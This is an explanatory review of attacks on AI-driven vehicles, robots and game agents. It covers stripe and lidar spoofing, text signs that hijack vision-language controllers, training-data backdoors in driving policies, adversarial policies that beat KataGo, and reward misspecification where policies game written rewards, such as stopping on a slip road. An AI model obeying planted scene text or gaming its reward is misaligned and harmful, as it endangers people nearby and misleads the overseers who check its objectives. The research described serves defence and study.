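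The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make an obstacle seem nearer or farther than it is. Stereo cameras estimate distance by matching points between two images, and repeated stripes produce several plausible matches.

### False lidar returns

Many automated vehicles also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their echoes. An attacker can send false pulses that make the vehicle detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that these pulses are hard to recognise because they reach the sensor by the same route as real echoes, and the attacker never touches the sensor or its data connection.

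Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested both attacks on a development vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the removal test, the vehicle travelled at 5 km/h on a closed private road at night, failed to detect a mock car and hit it. In separate sensor tests on a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, they removed objects from the sensor data at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. The attack can therefore hide objects from the sensor long enough to affect braking at 60 km/h, but the test of a complete driving system took place at walking pace.

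False lidar returns can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common positioning programs on ground vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of nearly 100% against three such programs in tests on a sensor rig similar to a mobile robot. An attacker can also corrupt lidar data without electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), ordinary mirrors added and removed objects in the data and led Autoware into hazardous manoeuvres.

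The usual defence is to compare lidar data with camera and radar data, but its effectiveness depends on how the software combines them. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision if the software relies mainly on lidar and the attack continues while the object is close. It is harder to hide an obstacle from a system that brakes whenever any sensor detects one, but a false object in one sensor's data is then enough to stop the vehicle. Requiring detection by two sensors prevents that false stop but makes it easier to hide a real obstacle.

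### Text that a controller reads as an instruction

Some newer robots and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs a decision in words. Such a model can treat the text on a sign in the scene as a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wordings and colours that would have this effect on GPT-4o, a commercial model, and InternVL, an open one. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used in the search. The last two use photographs from a small robot car whose way was blocked by another vehicle, and the attacker wanted the car to drive on.

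| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

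In a closed-loop simulation, a drone choosing between two roofs always landed on the clear one when neither had a sign. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The models' explanations show that they had noticed the danger. In one robot test, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that doing so was safe. GPT-4o was the easier of the two models to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

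A controller that must obey real signs cannot ignore text. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model drove forward as instructed despite a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence checks each piece of text against the visible scene. An unprotected model chose a roof with people on it because a sign labelled it safe, while the protected system detected the conflict and chose another roof. A false detour sign on an empty road would be harder to catch this way, because nothing visible contradicts it.

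### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a *backdoor*, a harmful response that appears only when the policy encounters a particular trigger. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was a manoeuvre by other cars, such as two cars passing the policy's car at once, one on each side. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data for policies in the MetaDrive simulator. On the easiest task, one poisoned policy reached its destination every time without the trigger and never with it, so ordinary held-out tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The researchers also added examples of correct driving in situations that resembled the trigger, such as a single car passing, because otherwise the policy reacted to those too. Smoothing the recorded paths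 before training cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the planted response was sudden braking, but left it at 100% for a sudden left turn. A second defence, which limits the influence of unusual examples and adds noise during training, left every failure rate at 100%.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it. Lin and colleagues noted in 2017 that researchers had already defeated defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks from adversarial examples. Some recent lidars recognise their own pulses by their timing pattern, which blocks many earlier attacks. Sato and colleagues designed an attack to overcome this feature and removed objects from the lidar's data in every trial until the vehicle was 40 metres away. A more elaborate pattern would require more laser power, which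 eye safety limits.

A policy that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. In *Off the Rails*, a planner trained on artificially varied images was the most resistant to physical patterns but remained highly vulnerable to direct changes in its input.

A fair test either gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence or assumes that the attack on the network succeeds. Wong and colleagues assumed success when they tested their two systems with GPS rules. They replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the cars still stayed in their lanes. This is stronger evidence for the rule than the failure of any particular attack pattern, but it covers only attackers who don't tamper with GPS. An attacker can also falsify GPS signals, and the rule would then steer the car by a false position.

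## How an opponent can exploit a policy's blind spots

An attacker who shares an environment with a policy, as another player, driver or pilot, can lead it into a mistake using only moves that any participant could make, without altering what its sensors receive. An *adversarial policy* is an agent trained to do this to one particular opponent, called the victim.

In 2020, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. The robots performed below human level, so their weakness might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this possibility in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human.

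### What the attacker can do, and how to measure success

Wang and colleagues assume a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker controls one player and can run the victim's network on any position to see what it would do, but cannot read its weights. The victim stays fixed while the attacker trains. Anyone who can run a copy of the system has this access.

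The *exploitability* of a policy π is the most that any opponent could gain against it, compared with perfect play on both sides:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent π′ that plays against π, and v is the payoff when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw colours at random, v is 0.5 because two perfect players would each win half the time. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against the policy, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. The true figure may be higher, because a better opponent may exist. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

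A high win rate does not prove that the victim has a blind spot, since a stronger player would also win. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at whether the adversary needed much less compute to train than the victim, and whether the results were *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats ordinary players, and ordinary players beat the adversary.

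### Training against a frozen copy

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

The main outputs of KataGo's network are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and each *visit* adds one position to the search. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the move probabilities to match the results of the search, and the estimated chance of winning to match the result of the game.

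Wang and colleagues kept most of this procedure for their adversary but made three changes:

1. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because its purpose is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the adversary's search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it takes the move from KataGo's network. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent plays as the adversary does.
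3. The adversary starts with a random network and faces an early version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search more.

The second change is an approximation, because it uses the move KataGo would choose without searching. Simulating KataGo's full search is usually impractical, because it would multiply the computation the adversary needs by the number of visits KataGo uses.

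### Passing too early

The first adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo seemed to control most of the territory. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, territory that still contains enemy stones does not count, so the adversary had more points.

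KataGo's network won three of a sample of 250 games, although after its last move in every game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost every game. A small amount of search, 32 visits per move, was also enough to stop the adversary.

### Capturing a ring of stones

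When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, they obtained a different attack, which they call *cyclic*. The adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could usually have saved the ring by capturing the group inside. But its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

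This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 82% of games with 1 million visits and 36 of 50 games (72%) with 10 million. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a later estimate lowered this to 10%.

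More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, picked out ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and it had learned to set its traps more moves in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

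### Losing to amateurs and beating other programs

The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, defeated it, and over more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Rating systems such as Elo place every player on a single scale and predict results from the difference between their ratings. They would give a novice practically no chance against KataGo, so a player's rating cannot be used to detect this kind of weakness.

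Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

People can use the attack too. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. An attacker who finds a weakness in an openly available system may therefore be able to use it against a closed system that shares it.

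### Why self-play left the hole

Self-play can fail to remove such weaknesses, although idealised versions of it provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers expected non-transitive results to become rare in games like Go as players improved. KataGo's only opponent during training was a program with the same misjudgement. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack one or avoid building one, so few games will correct the estimate.

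In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) regard self-play as a likely cause of this vulnerability, though they have not proved it. They trained two new Go programs from scratch by self-play and tested them against the original cyclic adversary during training. The programs became more vulnerable to it as they became stronger.

The error is specific to rings. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but one of the new programs estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% at 512 visits. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The problem resembles underspecification, since a rule for judging whether a group is safe can work in nearly every self-play game and still fail on rings.

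### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. In the table, the compute for an attack includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Attack | Attack's computing as a share of the victim's | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | Original ring | 10% | 97% |
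| None | 10 million | Original ring | 10% | 72% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New ring attack | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | New ring attack | 5% | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Continued from the ninth round | 26% | 42% |
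| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Adapted ring | 467% | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-made positions, with a ring attack already under way, to start a small share of the program's self-play games, at first about one in 1,250. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues then found a new attack that did not use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although it became much weaker when KataGo searched more.

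In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to the training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen to zero, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary to the May version. It learned to build a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine used the same idea to beat the December version, also at 4,096 visits, on his third attempt.

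Tseng and colleagues next automated the contest, running nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary and partly against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, with a modest amount of search, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already faced. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of games against the final one at 4,096 visits.

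They then attacked the final version with two adversaries. The adversary from the eighth round, after further training, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The other started from an early checkpoint and had seen none of the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% as much computing as the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That 4% is weak evidence of safety at higher visit counts, because the original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. Nobody can tell from a flat training curve whether this will happen again.

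All the adversaries in this experiment used rings and differed mainly in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

KataGo and most other strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which might fail on a ring that covers much of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program based on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professional players, but an adapted ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

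The 467% in the table overstates the compute this attack needed. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the adversary's total includes 2,223 GPU-days from the original attack and 409 for adapting it. Even the unadapted adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still reduce this vulnerability. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested such a network against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. It lost 23.91% of 720 games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But the adversary had never trained against the mixed network, and KataGo's history suggests that stopping a fixed attack is easier than stopping an adversary that can train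 against the new defense.

Tseng and colleagues draw the same distinction. In their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences, and KataGo always learned to beat the latest adversary. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find attacks with less computing. Another possibility is to train against a varied population of opponents. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger ones that KataGo's developers began to release that month, so it is not known whether today's strongest versions have the same weakness.

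### From Go to traffic, air combat and cyber defence

Tseng and colleagues argue that if researchers cannot make a program robust in Go, they will probably find it harder in more open-ended settings. Go seems to favour the defender because the program is far better than any human on average, the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. But other conditions in the experiments favoured the attacker, and these hold to different degrees in other settings.

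The adversaries practised against the exact program they would face, in a simulator that reproduced the rules of Go perfectly. Someone who buys a security product may be able to practise against it similarly in private. An attacker who wants to mislead an automated car needs its software and a simulator accurate enough for the attack to work on a real road. A military opponent may have no copy and would then have to rely on an attack developed against a similar system. Such an attack can be much less effective, as when the Go adversary won only 3.5% and 6.1% of its games against unfamiliar programs. A skilled person can recover much of that loss, as Pelrine did by winning 14 of 15 games.

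An attack that works 4% of the time is nearly useless to a pilot who gets one chance, but someone who can try it 50 times without being caught, with the same chance each time, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts against a computer network often take little effort, while each attempt against a car or an aircraft exposes the attacker to injury or arrest.

In Go, whatever hurts the victim helps the adversary. This is nearly true in air combat and cyber defence, but a driver who causes a crash usually suffers from it too. Most other drivers are therefore not trying to make an automated car fail, although some may gain from making it stop or give way. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers attacks by neutral agents in systems with several parties, which resemble traffic more than two-player games do.

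Traffic also needs a different measure of failure, because a driver willing to ram another car can cause a crash however well the other car drives. Tseng and colleagues propose a more useful standard called human robustness. A system fails it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently get a substantially better result. By this standard, being rammed from behind at a red light does not reveal a blind spot, but braking hard on an otherwise empty motorway whenever two cars pass at once does. Chen and colleagues produced a failure much like this with ordinary manoeuvres by other cars, but only after poisoning the training data, so their result does not show that normally trained driving policies have such weaknesses.

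Blind spots also occur in other games. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for situations in a football video game where a strong team of trained agents did worse than other policies, and found varied examples across the pitch. His method could place the ball and players anywhere, whereas a real opponent would have to reach those positions through play.

KataGo stayed fixed while each adversary trained, but an operator who records attacks and retrains quickly can make the attacker start again, as KataGo's developer did in February 2024. The adversary that beat the May version needed another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of the 41,511 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo itself. Retraining is slower when the system is a car or an aircraft, because each new version needs its own safety checks. The operator must also recognise the attack, which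 is difficult if every move was legal.

The ban on early passing, a simple rule outside the network, stopped the pass attack completely because that attack depended on a single action. A rule that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead could work the same way. There is no obvious point at which a rule could stop the ring attack, since each of KataGo's moves looks reasonable until the last few.

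Limiting a policy to a smaller domain can also make it harder to exploit. The original ring attack worked only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and none of the later attacks worked on boards smaller than 11 by 11. A program can play almost perfectly on very small boards, which leaves an opponent little to exploit. Similarly, other road users have fewer ways to create an unfamiliar situation for a slow shuttle on a fixed route than for a car that drives anywhere, though even a short route has far more possible situations than a small Go board.

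## How a written reward comes to favour the wrong behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward, much as an adversary in Go searches for positions that its victim misjudges. It keeps whatever it finds, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward contains a mistake. Researchers often call the written objective a *proxy* and the intended objective the *true reward*. In experiments they write down both, train the policy on the proxy, and use the true reward only to measure how far the policy falls short of the intended objective.

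### How the two objectives part

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied a simulated motorway where a learned policy controls a few cars and the rest behave like human drivers. The policy's cars have to join from a slip road. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration, but the written reward is average speed. The two come apart in stages:

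1. On ordinary behaviour they agree. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys.
2. Training changes the policy in whatever direction raises average speed. Some of these changes, such as merging smoothly, also shorten journeys.
3. The highest speeds turn out to lie in behaviour that human drivers almost never show. The policy stops its car on the slip road, so that the traffic on the motorway does not have to slow down.
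4. There the agreement ends. Average speed goes up, and so does the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrives.

Suppose 20 cars on a motorway travel at 30 m/s if nobody joins, but one more car merging would slow them all to 27 m/s. If the extra car merges, the average speed of all 21 cars is 27 m/s. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6 m/s, so a reward for average speed favours keeping it there. Average speed was a sensible measure for the traffic the designers had in mind, but training also included traffic they had not considered.

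### Where the gap comes from

A driving reward has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car into one number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that if an item is left out, how well the car does on it has no effect on the reward. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, trained a planner by reinforcement learning with a reward that measured only how close its planned path was to a human driver's. The planner scored 3.9 out of 100 on one measure of comfort, compared with 84.5 when the reward was an overall driving score that includes comfort.

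*Reward shaping* adds rewards for behaviour that usually helps, to guide the policy before it can reach the real goal. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found reward shaping in 13. The added rewards encouraged behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or staying in one lane. Each of these does harm in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

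Shaping can also let a car collect reward indefinitely by driving in circles, if it rewards the car for moving towards its destination but does not penalise it for moving away. A safer design bases the reward on the change in a score that depends only on the car's position, such as its distance from the destination, so that gains and losses cancel out over a full circle.

A reward can include everything that matters and still have the wrong weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and receives a small penalty for every moment without progress. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per second for waiting and 5 for a collision, which ends the trip. If the obstacle will stay for more than 50 seconds, waiting for it to clear brings a larger total penalty than hitting it, so the policy with the highest reward drives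 into it at once.

A reward can also favour the wrong behaviour because of how it is measured. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways, and so rewards a policy for pushing congestion onto local streets. Progress along a route is also hard to measure well. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but Knox and colleagues much prefer the second. Sometimes the policy can influence the measurement itself. In one of Leike and colleagues' toy environments, a robot that waters tomatoes can stand in a spot from which every plant appears to be watered.

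### What a crash has to cost

Anyone can check the weight on collisions with a short calculation, before any training. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre, a crash costs C, and a crash ends a trip of D kilometres halfway. A parked car earns 0. If a trip ends in a crash with probability q, its average reward is:

(1 − q)·D + q·(D/2 − C)

Setting this equal to 0 gives the *indifference point*, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same:

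q = D / (C + D/2)

The car covers D − qD/2 kilometres on an average trip. Dividing that by q gives the distance per crash, which is exactly C kilometres whatever the length of the trip. The crash penalty therefore sets a safety standard, whether or not its designer thought of it as one.

With C = 20 and trips of 10 km, the indifference point is one crash every 20 km, or a crash on 40% of trips. Any policy safer than that outscores a parked car. With C = 3, the formula gives a probability above 1, so parking is never the better choice. Even a car that is certain to crash earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is more than the zero a parked car earns. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, C has to be a million.

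A policy's crash rate may still be below the indifference point, since each crash it avoids raises its score. The weight matters when safety and progress conflict. With C = 20, a risky manoeuvre that adds 1 to the score raises the expected score as long as its added crash risk is below about 5%. The Tartu reward described earlier adds 0.25 for each waypoint and subtracts up to 2 for a collision at 10 m/s. On those two terms alone, reaching eight waypoints offsets one such collision.

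### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published work. They examined ten of the 19 papers in their review in detail, and nine of those gave enough information for the calculation. In seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination earned more reward than one that never left its parking space.

The other two rewards ranked those outcomes correctly but still made driving worthwhile at far too high a crash rate. None of the nine had an indifference point as safe as the researchers' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, driving was worthwhile for a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as that driver. The estimate is rough, because it multiplies the age group's crash rate by 37 to account for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither point comes close to explaining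 a gap that large for the other eight.

Most of these rewards probably came from trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. This catches blatant faults, but only those that appear with the algorithm and amount of training used during the adjustment. Others may appear with a stronger algorithm or a longer run.

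One practical argument for a small crash penalty is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so a very large penalty can teach it to stand still instead of learning to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the policy improves. Either way, the true reward stays fixed, because it describes the task and should not depend on how well the current policy performs.

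Some successful designs avoid this difficulty by giving up on the indifference test. *CaRL* (2025) rewards a car mainly for the share of its route that it completes, and punishes infractions by ending the run or scaling down the reward. The resulting policy did much better on a CARLA benchmark than others trained with more complicated rewards. But if those are the only penalties, the total can never fall below zero, so a car that crashes halfway still scores at least as well as a parked one. A reward like this may be a good way to teach driving, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether the car is safe enough to drive.

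### Why a simplified reward is almost never safe to maximise

It would help to know in advance that a written reward could never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the expected return on one can never lower it on the other.

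In one example, the owner of a household robot values three clean rooms equally. A written reward that gives 1 each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner values cleaning those two rooms twice as much.

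The first reward passes only because the robot has so few options. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin each day to decide whether to clean the attic, and never cleans any other room. This policy earns 0.5 on average, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. The owner values the coin-toss policy at 0.5 and cleaning only the kitchen at 1, so the reward ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can give any probability to each action, a written reward always ranks some worse policy above a better one, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a small change in the action probabilities changes it only slightly. If two policies tie on the written reward but differ on the true one, a slight change can push the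 better policy's written score below the other's, even though its true score is still higher. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent this.

The definition counts any reversal, however small, even between policies that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. Their proof shows that the reward alone cannot guarantee that hacking won't occur. Any guarantee has to come from limiting the policies available or how hard training optimises.

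### What more capable agents do with a faulty reward

Pan and colleagues measured how often the problem occurs when the reward is known to be faulty. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and varied the agents' capability, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

More capable agents generally earned more written reward, but for five of the nine written rewards they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt. On the motorway, cars controlled by small networks merged and slightly slowed the other cars, while cars controlled by networks above a certain size stopped on the slip road. In the pandemic simulation, the written reward left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak. Other increases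 in capability also lowered the true reward. Longer training did so in the Atari game after an initial rise, and finer control of acceleration did so in traffic.

Because the change can be sudden, good behaviour in a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will behave well. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, and random guessing would score 50%.

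Four of the nine rewards caused no such drop. In one version of the Atari game, the agents that flew better earned more of both rewards. The experiments therefore do not establish how often ordinary, carefully written rewards fail, but they show that greater capability can make a fault worse, whereas it usually reduces brittleness.

### Keeping a policy close to trusted behaviour

In most of these experiments, the written and true rewards were positively correlated even when gaming occurred. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this fact to give a more practical definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A written reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns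 less true reward than the base policy.

Whether a written reward correlates with the true reward depends on the base policy. Average speed correlates positively with the true reward when a model of human driving controls the cars, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the behaviour of their own agents on the same kind of road. The correlation also depends on which objective is chosen as the true reward. In Pan and colleagues' insulin experiment, the written reward was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar simulator with health as the true reward and a written reward that prioritised saving money on insulin.

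The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (written gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The term χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action that the new policy produces, its frequency under the new policy is divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios minus 1.

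Suppose r = 0.8. If the new policy's choices are on average twice as common as before, χ² is 1, and a written gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. If the policy raises its written gain to 2 by making choices that are on average 17 times as common as before, χ² is 16 and the bound falls to −0.5, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for this distance from the written reward, and compare this penalty with one based only on how the policy's actions differ in each situation. The table gives the true reward in three simulations; higher (less negative) values are better.

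| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Written reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the results were disastrous. The penalty on actions prevented this but brought no improvement in two of the three settings. In the insulin simulation, if a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, every action looks nearly normal, but the patient's glucose can still end up far outside the healthy range. The same accumulation of small differences makes imitation fail in a closed loop.

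The method has three weaknesses. First, a developer who cannot measure the true reward does not know r, and the figures in the table use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which can only be found by measuring the true reward. Second, the penalty discourages good strategies that the base policy never tried, and in the pandemic simulation no penalised policy did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Third, the guarantee no longer holds if the policy does anything the base policy never does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

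### Ordering or separating the objectives

When a reward is a weighted sum of objectives, enough progress can make up for a collision. One way to prevent this is to rank the objectives instead of adding them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) rank safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their policy takes each objective in turn and discards the actions that are clearly worse on it, so progress only affects the choice between actions that are about equally safe. They tested it at junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA driving simulator, against a similar policy trained on a weighted sum.

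| Traffic density | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The ranking helped at every density, but a car that collides in more than a third of its runs is still very unsafe. Since the ranking already put safety first, the remaining collisions probably come more from what the policy failed to learn than from what its reward favoured.

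Under a strict ranking, a policy that never trades clearance for progress may keep the car still, because nearly any movement brings it slightly closer to something. Abouelazm and colleagues avoid this by ignoring differences below a chosen tolerance. The developer still has to set that tolerance, and the results are sensitive to it. With a looser tolerance, the collision rate in the densest traffic was 51.2% instead of 35.3%. Their 2025 reward kept a weighted sum but added a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, which cut collisions by 21% on average. They chose not to put progress last in that reward because the car might never move.

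Developers can also give each objective its own training signal. Yao and colleagues did this for the separate measures that make up a driving benchmark's score, and their planner scored 88.6, compared with 87.8 when trained on a single combined score. The gain is small. Because the benchmark combines the same measures that the planner trained on, the higher score shows that the planner got better at the written objective, but it may not have come any closer to the intended one.

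### Learned rewards and known loopholes

If nobody can write down the true reward, a model can learn one from human judgements. The learned reward is then another proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes it as a mixture:

learned reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

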